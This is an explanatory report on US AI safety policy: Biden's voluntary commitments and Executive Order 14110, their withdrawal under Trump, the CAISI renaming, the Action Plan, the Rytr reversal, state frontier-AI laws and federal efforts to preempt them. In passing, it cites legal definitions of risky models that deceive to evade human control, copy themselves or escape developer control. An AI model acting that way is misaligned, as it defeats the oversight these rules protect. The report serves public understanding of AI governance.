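# US government support for leading AI companies and the retreat from AI safety regulation

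## How AI was regulated in the United States before 2025

Most of the companies that build the world's most capable AI systems are in the United States, which has no general law governing them. Since January 2025 the federal government has withdrawn safety requirements that an earlier administration placed on those companies, tried to stop the states from setting their own, and helped the industry with land, power, contracts and exports. In 2026, after new models showed strong hacking abilities, it also began to review some models before release, mostly through voluntary or improvised arrangements. Supporters of this policy would rely on existing law and voluntary commitments, with few binding duties specific to AI. Critics say the industry has shaped policy to serve its own interests. Others argue instead that big companies use safety rules to shut out smaller rivals.

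Before 2025 the United States had very few AI safety rules, meaning requirements that developers test models, report dangers, or limit release because the models could cause serious harm. The leading AI companies build frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time, or supply the chips and computing power for them. These companies are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia.

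### Who can make AI rules

Congress has the broadest power. It can pass a statute that binds every company in the country, set up an agency to enforce it, and decide what federal agencies may spend. It can also override state law, which lawyers call preemption. Congress has used little of this power on AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted hundreds of bills since 2017 that mentioned artificial intelligence and fewer than 30 that had become law by May 2025. Nearly half of those were provisions inside spending or defense bills. The most expansive, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, set up an office, committees and research programs. None of the enacted laws gave any agency broad authority to regulate how companies develop or use AI. Members have kept proposing legislation, and Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles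 with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported dozens of bills in both chambers to regulate the industry or help it grow.

A president can act much faster by issuing an executive order, which is a directive to federal agencies. But the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* explains that an order has legal effect only if it rests on a power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated. Congress can pass a law to override an order that rests on delegated power, according to the National Constitution Center's *Defining the President's Constitutional Powers to Issue Executive Orders*, but it cannot directly revoke one that rests on the president's exclusive constitutional powers. A later president can revoke either kind with a signature. LawAI, a legal research organization, points out in discussing the orders on AI that a president generally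 cannot invalidate a state law by executive order.

Federal agencies can write regulations that bind private companies, within the authority their statutes give them. Sehgal (2026) explained to Vermont's legislature in *AI Executive Order Presentation* that a valid regulation can preempt state law, although an executive order cannot. The president has only partial control over some agencies. President Joe Biden's main order on AI excluded the independent regulators, including the Federal Trade Commission, from its definition of "agency", and he could only encourage them to take part.

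States can pass laws to protect their residents' safety without federal authorization, but federal law can block them. The most obvious obstacle is conflict preemption, which Steptoe's *Executive Order on AI* says arises when a company cannot comply with both state and federal law. Because Congress has passed no general AI statute, a state AI law has little federal law to conflict with. Courts also read the Constitution's Commerce Clause as forbidding states to discriminate against out-of-state businesses, but Sehgal thought state AI laws would probably survive that test because they do not seem to target such businesses.

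Courts settle these disputes only after someone sues. They can strike down an order, a regulation or a state law but cannot write a testing regime to replace it. In Axios' *Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court* (2025), legal experts named some grounds for a challenge: Congress, not the president, controls spending; the First Amendment limits regulation of content; and agencies may not exceed their statutory authority.

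Without a federal AI statute, executive orders and state laws mattered more than they otherwise would have. A president who wanted safety rules had to find the authority for them in an older law, and the next president could undo them in a day. In 2024, Colorado passed a consumer-protection law for AI, and California required developers to label AI-generated content and disclose what data they trained on. California's legislature also passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain very large models to test them before release and allowed the state's attorney general to sue over critical harms, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

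### The voluntary commitments of 2023

The Biden administration began by seeking promises from AI companies. In July 2023, seven of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to the eight commitments set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They would test new models, with help from outside experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons, hacking, and the ability to copy themselves. They would share information about risks with governments and each other, and protect their unreleased model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters). They would reward outsiders who found flaws, make AI-generated audio and images recognizable, and publish reports on each major model's abilities and limits. They would also research risks to society, such as bias, and build AI for problems like cancer and climate change.

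Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. xAI did not sign. Under the July 2023 text, pledges about particular models covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, which excluded GPT-4 and its contemporaries. A company somewhat behind the frontier could have kept releasing models without triggering those pledges. The September version instead compared new models with the signing company's own most advanced model.

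The July document called the commitments "only a first step" toward binding obligations, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described them as a bridge to government action. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force.

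*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the eight commitments, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, with eleven companies scoring zero.

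These scores reflect what companies disclosed as much as what they did. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company has reasonable grounds for not describing how it protects its model weights. Some signatories largely did not develop models, so they had few weights to protect. The design of the commitments seems a more serious problem than the scores. The White House set no penalties and created no way to monitor compliance, so outsiders often could not tell whether a company had privately kept a promise or ignored it.

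The commitments outlived Biden's presidency, since his successor never undid them. They remained promises.

### Executive Order 14110 and the duty to report

On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The order gave more than 50 federal agencies over 100 tasks, according to the Congressional Research Service, and most of the tasks concerned the government's own work. The main binding requirement for the leading AI companies came from section 4.2, which directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from them.

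A president needs authority from a statute to make private companies hand over test results. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which presidents use to prepare American industry to supply the national defense. One provision lets the president obtain information, require reports and inspect records "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including to study what the country's industrial base can do. Earlier orders had passed that power to the Commerce Department, which had passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security.

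Whether the act covers AI safety is debatable. Its definition of national defense includes military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, and directly related activity. The bureau argued in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and radar already use AI and will need the most capable models to stay competitive. It concluded that the government must know who is building such models, how reliable they are, how well their owners protect them from theft, and what an adversary could do with them. That reasoning ties safety testing to defense supply, but it would not obviously support rules on matters such as bias in hiring software.

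*Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, defines "dual-use foundation models" as broadly trained models, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or could easily be modified to do so. Its examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

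Such abilities are hard to establish before a model exists, so the order used the amount of computation in training as a stand-in. Until Commerce set other criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (additions or multiplications), or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report if their machines could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days.

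A company over the model threshold had to tell the government about:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected that work from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they secured them;
- how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw out dangerous behavior, and what the company had done to reduce the dangers.

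The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards body, was to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of relevant tests they had chosen to run.

The bureau began collecting information on 26 January 2024, when it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. In September it proposed a permanent system. Any company that had passed the threshold, or expected to within six months, would notify the bureau by email every quarter. The bureau would reply with questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer in confidence. The bureau estimated that compliance would take 5,000 hours a year across all respondents, and that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. All or virtually all models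 then in use fell below the 10^26 threshold, so the rule was aimed at the next generation. It was still a proposal when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The order therefore placed few binding requirements on developers. Section 4.2 required companies to report, but it did not require a license or let Commerce block or delay a release. The order also told Commerce to use a different statute, on economic emergencies, to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers training large models. Most of the other provisions affecting developers called for guidance. NIST had 270 days to produce guidelines and best practices to promote "consensus industry standards", but developers did not have to follow them.

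The AI Safety Institute was part of this voluntary approach. The Commerce Department founded it within NIST in November 2023 to develop tests and guidance for advanced models. It had no statutory basis and could not compel companies to submit models, so it relied on agreements with them. Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements lacked provisions for public transparency about the testing and did not include every frontier company. In June 2025 the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

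### What the companies want from government

The leading AI companies have different businesses, so a rule that heavily burdens one may not affect another. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) noted that a company's responsibilities depend on its role in developing AI.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mainly sell access to closed models, which run on the company's servers so that customers never receive the weights. A closed developer can monitor use and withdraw a model that causes trouble, and it has commercial reasons to guard its weights whatever the law requires. Disclosure requirements are less welcome to closed developers, because rivals can read what they disclose. Before 2025, Meta released the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download. A developer that releases weights cannot recall the model or see what people do with it, so a law that holds developers responsible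 for later misuse threatens open release far more than closed. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, sold access to its Grok models and also released the weights of an early one.

Nvidia designs the chips on which most of these models run. It profits when anyone builds more data centers, and limits on selling chips abroad matter more to it than rules on testing. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computing power, so they have a stake in policy on land, electricity and construction permits. Biden's reporting rules for clusters and foreign customers targeted businesses like theirs. Some companies have several of these interests at once. Google builds models, designs chips and runs a cloud business, while Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon in Anthropic. Biden's order treated this concentration as a problem in its own right and told agencies to address the risk that dominant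 firms would use their control of chips, computing power, cloud storage and data against competitors.

### Removing rules, giving help and blocking other rule-makers

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry uses its influence to steer public policy toward its own interest and away from the public's. People debating capture in AI often conflate three kinds of government action that require different legal powers and benefit different firms.

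When a president revokes a reporting requirement, the companies it covered no longer have to comply, but states can still impose a similar one. The requirement in Order 14110 covered at most 15 companies.

A government can give AI companies material help, meaning land, electricity, contracts, or support for sales abroad, and still regulate them strictly. It could lease a company a site for a data center and still insist on testing every model trained there, much as it buys aircraft from manufacturers whose planes it also certifies.

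If Congress preempted state AI laws without setting a federal standard, companies would escape even duties that no legislature had yet written, and a state that later found a danger could not act on it. A president acting alone cannot directly preempt state laws, but can sue states, threaten their funding or press Congress for a statute. A company might want any one of these things without the others. For example, a chip maker may care about exports but not about state testing laws, while a model developer may welcome a federal testing rule because it would replace fifty state ones.

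## Federal safety requirements withdrawn since January 2025

Trump made the biggest legal change on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, when he revoked Executive Order 14110. This ended the federal duty of frontier developers to report their safety tests, and none of the orders and memos of the following year imposed a similar duty. Most of those later measures dealt with how agencies use AI themselves, what the government's testing institute works on, or when a company that sells an AI tool is liable for what its customers do with it. Much of the government's own safety work continued. The administration also created one new requirement, on political bias, for companies that sell AI models to the government.

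### The end of the reporting duty

Trump revoked Order 14110 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Executive Order 14148, which also cancelled dozens of Biden's other orders and memoranda on subjects from border policy to climate. Its introduction criticizes diversity programs, immigration policy and climate regulation, but gives no AI-specific reason for the revocation.

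After the revocation of Biden's order, the Commerce Department had no presidential instruction to collect reports from AI developers. The Defense Production Act, the statute behind those reports, stayed in force, so a later president could order them again. The revocation also left in place what agencies had already done under the order, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025).

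Three days later, Trump issued Executive Order 14179, published as the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It uses the word "safe" only in the title of Biden's Order 14110. Three of Trump's advisers had to review all actions agencies had taken under that earlier order and identify any that might obstruct the new policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed, and grant exemptions in the meantime. Trump also asked for an AI action plan within 180 days and a revision of two budget office memos within 60.

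The introduction to Order 14179 describes the order as revoking AI policies, but the operative sections repeal no rule by name, so the order's effect depended on what agencies did next.

### How agencies use AI themselves

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues the instructions that federal agencies follow in their internal operations. In March 2024 it told them to apply a set of safeguards before using AI that affected people's rights or safety, and to stop using any system that fell short. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) point out that agencies use AI for tasks as varied as spotting invasive bullfrogs and assessing veterans' risk of suicide. They also note that Congress had called for guidance on agencies' use of AI in laws of 2020 and 2022. Because of those laws, guidance was still needed after Trump revoked Biden's order, though he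 could have the rules rewritten.

The replacement, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, came out on 3 April 2025. It covers "high-impact AI", meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects, and someone outside the development team must review that assessment. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators, keep humans able to intervene, and let affected people appeal where appropriate. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using noncompliant systems. The deadline in Biden's version had been 1 December 2024.

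An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard if it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations, and the agency must normally publish a summary of the waiver. According to MeriTalk, an official fact sheet recast these officers as "change agents and AI advocates". An officer whose job is to promote AI may be more willing to grant waivers.

Friedler and Selbst compared the two versions line by line. Friedler had contributed to Biden's memo and so had some stake in finding that it lasted, but the texts support their main conclusion: the definition of AI, the list of safeguards and the duty to stop using noncompliant systems carried over. Most of the losses were in individual rights. Agencies no longer have to notify people whom an AI-assisted decision has harmed, or offer them a way to opt out of such decisions. A specific duty to monitor for discrimination became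 a general duty to look for adverse effects, including violations of civil rights law. OMB also dropped election systems and many uses in education from the list of systems it presumes to be high-impact. Because the memo shrank from about 14,700 words to 9,700, Friedler and Selbst could not always tell whether a cut was a change in policy or just editing.

A companion memo on purchasing, however, bars vendors from training their commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent, a restriction that Brookings did not find in Biden's version.

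In a White House announcement (2025), Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy" for agencies' slow adoption of AI. The changes matter to people whose benefits or medical care depend on a government system, but much less to the safety of frontier models, because neither version of the memo told companies how to develop or release those models. The rules would apply to a developer only as a supplier to the government.

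### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He announced the change in a Commerce Department press release, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He did not need an act of Congress because no statute had created the institute.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". This is a strange description of the AI Safety Institute because it had no power to regulate anyone.

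The new mission kept the central work of seeking voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified tests of AI abilities that might threaten national security, and helping write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems. CAISI would stay inside NIST. The Commerce Department also gave it more commercial and geopolitical jobs: serving as the industry's main point of contact in government, examining rival countries' models for hidden backdoors, and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

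Commentators disagreed about how much changed when the US AI Safety Institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and global competition.

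MacKenzie seems right about the tests and Carvao about the priorities. Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Biden's order had listed those dangers too, along with models that evade human control through deception. Lutnick did not rule out work on loss of control, but "demonstrable" suggests that a risk needs evidence before CAISI spends much time on it, and clear evidence of loss of control may come late.

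### The AI Action Plan

The plan that Trump had requested in January appeared on 23 July 2025 and did not itself change any law. The text, available in the AGORA archive of AI policy documents as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), has three parts, on innovation, on infrastructure, and on diplomacy and security. The second and third contain the measures on data centers, power and exports. Nearly all the plan's concrete content is in lists of "recommended policy actions". Most of these are assigned to particular agencies, and few have deadlines.

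The first part of America's AI Action Plan opens with regulation. It says Biden's executive order on AI "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", which implies that the regime did not yet exist. The plan recommends asking businesses and the public which federal rules hold AI back, and having the Office of Management and Budget work with every federal agency to revise or repeal rules that hinder AI unnecessarily.

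Under the plan, agencies that award discretionary AI funding should consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit the funding if the state's rules might make it less effective. The plan also says the federal government should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation. It does not define a burdensome law or a prudent one, so the officials awarding the money would have to decide.

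Another clause directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to identifying and handling the risks of AI systems. Friedler and Selbst observe that the framework lets each organization decide how much risk to tolerate, so an organization could follow it and still take few precautions. Removing the three subjects would therefore not relieve any company of a duty, but developers would learn which harms the government no longer wants to emphasize.

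The plan also contains a good deal of safety work:

- **Interpretability and control.** The drafters acknowledged that the inner workings of frontier systems "are poorly understood". They recommended that the Defense Department's research agency, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation, fund work on explaining why models produce the outputs they do, on keeping AI systems under control, and on making them resist deliberate attempts to mislead them.
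- **Model evaluation.** CAISI would test frontier models for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, "in partnership with frontier AI developers". Agencies would get guidelines for running tests of their own and would meet researchers at least twice a year to compare methods.
- **Biosecurity.** Institutions with federal research funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences and verify their customers. The drafters wanted enforcement here and explicitly rejected relying on "voluntary attestation".
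- **Incident response.** Federal cybersecurity officials would add AI failures to their emergency procedures, and a new center would share information about AI security threats with operators of critical infrastructure.

*Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, described the section on red tape as taking "a clear deregulatory stance". *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, from ARI, the group that employs MacKenzie, picked out policies that "increase oversight and mitigate risks". Both descriptions are accurate. The plan called for officials to learn much more about dangerous models, but none of its clauses on evaluation would make a developer submit a model or delay a release. Its firmest safety rule would apply to research laboratories and their DNA suppliers.

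### The Federal Trade Commission and the Rytr case

The plan also recommended that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) review the AI investigations it had begun under Biden, along with all its final orders, and seek to undo any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The first result concerned Rytr, a small company that sells an AI writing assistant.

The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which covers AI companies. In September 2024 it announced cases against five companies in a campaign called Operation AI Comply, as Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* recounts. One of them, Rytr, offered a tool that could write customer reviews on request. According to company records, some users had generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews. Rytr settled, and a final order in December 2024 banned it from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials.

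A year later, on 22 December 2025, the commission cancelled that order with the company's consent. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* rejects both legal theories behind the case. The first was that a business breaks the law by giving others the means to deceive the public. The commission said this theory covers a business that supplies deceptive marketing material, sells an inherently deceptive product, or has reason to know that a customer will use its product to deceive. The 2024 complaint showed none of these, and did not allege that anyone had published a fake review written with Rytr. The second theory was unfairness, which requires a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. The commission found no adequate allegation of injury, and thought the tool could honestly be used to draft reviews for customers to edit.

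Andrew Ferguson, by then the FTC's chairman, had dissented from the original case. He wrote that its logic would also make the makers of pencils, printers and word processors liable for false advertisements. The comparison has some force, but a pencil maker, unlike an AI company, has no record of a customer writing a thousand reviews, and such a customer is probably not describing their own purchases. The underlying disagreement is about how much a company must know about misuse before it becomes responsible, a question that also applies to developers of much more capable models.

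The Action Plan's role in the reversal is uncertain. The commission wrote that the plan "requires" it to review old orders, but the plan presents this as a recommendation. Ferguson had already reached the same legal conclusion in September 2024, before Trump's election, so the commission under his leadership might have dropped the Rytr order without the plan.

The legal change was narrow because it lifted one ban on one company and left the statute as it was, so a later commission could try the theory again. The FTC also said it would keep pursuing companies that use AI to break the law or deceive customers about what their AI can do, citing its order against DoNotPay as an example. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* called the reversal the commission's first action to implement the plan. The reversal affected consumer protection and did not affect tests for dangerous abilities.

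### A new requirement for vendors

On the day the Action Plan appeared, Trump also signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025). The order criticizes an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers when users requested pictures of them. Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models sold to private customers behave, but that it has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. A company can avoid the order by not selling to federal agencies.

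Federal agencies may now buy a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, only if its developer followed two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires the model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars the model from slanting its answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI". It also bars the developer from deliberately building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. New contracts must include these terms. If a vendor breaks them and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing the model.

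OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned this into documentation requirements for vendors on 11 December 2025. OMB kept both principles but left out the words "such as DEI". A vendor must supply at least its acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, user guidance, and a way for users to report biased answers. Agencies can also ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests, the standing instructions that shape the model's answers, any changes made to satisfy a foreign government's rules, and other information, but they should avoid demanding model weights. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures, and the memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it. It does not apply to national security systems, though OMB encouraged agencies to follow it there where practicable.

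These terms bind vendors more tightly than the voluntary commitments of 2023 did, because a company can lose a contract for violating them. But they are hard to enforce, since neither Trump nor OMB specified a test for neutrality or a passing score. Vendors can also meet part of the neutrality principle by disclosing how they instruct their models. In the online publication Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticized OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies need to amend only "to the extent practicable".

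The requirement has some incidental value for safety, because the summary documents often list a model's known risks and what the developer did about them. But vendors write these documents for customers of a finished product, whereas the reports under Executive Order 14110 also covered models that a company was still planning to train.

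## The effort to stop states from regulating AI

After Trump ended the federal requirement to report safety tests, states became the main source of new safety rules for frontier developers. California and New York both passed such rules in 2025. Trump and his allies in Congress have tried to block state AI laws through a federal statute, lawsuits and threats to withhold federal money. Congress had not passed a statute blocking these laws by early December 2026. The clearest retreat by a state came when Colorado's own legislature rewrote its AI law.

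### What the main state laws require

Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, a year after he vetoed the stricter SB 1047. It took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as Biden's revoked order. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

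A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to reduce the risk, and how it protects the model's weights. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The harm must come from a model that gives expert help with a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control.

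Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model, and large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments. All frontier developers have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident. If lives are in imminent danger, they have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. Employees who work on these risks get legal protection if they report a danger.

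California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, including for breaking a promise in its own framework. Companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments faced no such penalty. But the state cannot delay a release, and each company writes its own framework, so a company could publish a weak one, follow it and still comply with the law.

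New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. The original bill would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed this ban and brought the text close to California's, with the same thresholds for computation and revenue. The maximum fine fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's law is stricter than California's in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

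Colorado's law covers automated decisions about people, such as whether someone gets a job, a loan or an apartment, and has little to do with frontier models. The 2024 version, SB 24-205, required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes how the legislature replaced that version in May 2026 with SB 26-189, a narrower law based on notices to consumers. The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination, the detailed impact assessments and the disclosures to the attorney general. Developers must still give their business customers technical documentation on matters such as a system's intended uses, limits and categories of training data.

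SB 26-189 has no size threshold and covers even nonprofits (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). It applies when a system's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome. The business must tell people that it uses such a system. After an unfavorable decision, it must explain the system's role, let the person correct inaccurate data and offer human review. Violations fall under Colorado's consumer protection act, which allows fines of up to $20,000 each. For the first three years, however, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a problem before suing. This law, too, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

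The effect of preemption would therefore depend on which state laws Congress overrode. If Congress overrode only laws on how companies develop AI, the safety duties in California and New York would go, but most of Colorado's protections for job applicants and tenants would remain. If it overrode every state law on AI, all of Colorado's protections would go too.

### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans made the first serious attempt in May 2025, when they added a clause to Trump's main tax and spending bill that barred states for ten years from enforcing almost any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. It exempted criminal laws and general laws that treat AI like any other technology. It set no federal safety standard to replace the state laws. The House passed the bill 215 to 214. Republican representative Marjorie Taylor Greene later said she had not known about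 the clause and would have voted against the bill because of it.

The Senate was using a budget procedure that lets a simple majority pass a bill but excludes provisions with only an incidental effect on the budget. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, therefore turned the ban into a condition on funding. States that wanted part of a new $500 million fund would have to stop enforcing their AI laws, though in principle a state could refuse the money and keep its laws.

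Much of the opposition came from Republicans. Seventeen Republican governors asked congressional leaders to remove the moratorium, and 40 attorneys general from both parties also objected. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri opposed it as a gift to technology companies. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee worried about children online and about her state's musicians, whose voices a 2024 state law protected from AI imitation. Democrats objected that Congress would remove the only existing protections and offer none of its own.

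Blackburn and Cruz briefly agreed on a five-year version of the moratorium with exemptions for child safety and for people's voices and likenesses. The exemptions would not have covered laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and critics thought this wording would make the exemptions useless. Blackburn abandoned the deal within a day or so, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

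That margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption. Even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once the deal had collapsed, because voting against removal would have gained him nothing. The episode suggests instead that even the Republican majority could not unite behind a moratorium without any federal protections.

### The defense bill

In November 2025 House Majority Leader Steve Scalise tried to attach preemption to the defense authorization bill, which Congress passes every year and members are reluctant to vote down. Trump supported him, publicly calling for one federal standard instead of fifty state ones.

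The same coalition formed again. Thirty-six attorneys general signed a letter against the idea. Hawley and Greene opposed it, as did Republican governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who wanted to keep their states' power to protect children and consumers. Some members of Congress also disliked putting an unrelated and disputed measure into a military policy bill. Scalise conceded in early December that the defense bill would not include the measure and said Republicans would look for another way to pass it.

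### Executive Order 14365

On 11 December 2025, Trump issued an executive order on state AI laws without Congress. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) calls for "a minimally burdensome national standard" and directs several agencies to act against state laws until Congress passes one. Trump argued that fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, that some states force developers to build ideological bias into their models, and that some state laws reach beyond state borders.

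Like any executive order, it cannot by itself cancel a state law. The Constitution gives supremacy to federal statutes, treaties and the Constitution, not to a president's instructions to agencies, so Trump could only tell agencies to use powers they already had. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), another law firm's analysis, therefore advised that state AI laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress intervenes. DeSantis made the same point in public.

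**Lawsuits.** The order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It suggests arguing that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or conflicts with existing federal regulations. Neither argument looks strong against SB 53. There is still little federal AI law for it to conflict with, and in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on pork even though most of the affected farms were in other states. But the task force may also sue on any other ground the attorney general thinks valid, and the government's main case so far relies on free speech and equal protection.

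The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to publish an evaluation of state AI laws that identified "onerous" ones. It had to include at least those that require models to alter truthful outputs and those that may compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The second category could include SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which consist largely of disclosure requirements.

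Under the order, states on the Commerce list would lose access to "non-deployment" funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which Congress created in 2021 to extend internet access. These funds are the money left over after a state has paid to build networks. Other agencies had to consider whether they could deny discretionary grants to states with conflicting AI laws unless those states agreed not to enforce the laws during the grant period.

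This may be the order's strongest threat, because a state short of money might comply without any court ruling. It is also open to legal challenge, because the Supreme Court has held that conditions on federal grants must be clear to the states and related to the purpose of the spending, and Congress said nothing about AI laws when it set up BEAD. The order seems to be written with such a challenge in mind, since it applies the ban only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

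The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. But the commission regulates communications networks, and no statute clearly gives it power over AI models. The Federal Trade Commission had to issue a policy statement explaining when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state law. The theory is that a state forces a company to deceive its customers when it requires the company's model to alter a truthful output. This theory is hard to apply to a system that ranks job applicants, because a ranking is a prediction or a judgment and often has no single true value. A policy statement also lacks the force of law, since it only tells the public how an agency interprets a statute.

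The order also names subjects that it would leave to the states, including child safety, data center infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI. But these exemptions apply only to the legislation that the president's advisers were to draft for Congress, so the order does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law or Commerce from putting one on its list. In February 2026 the White House opposed a bill by a Republican legislator in Utah that would have required frontier developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection. The bill did not pass that session.

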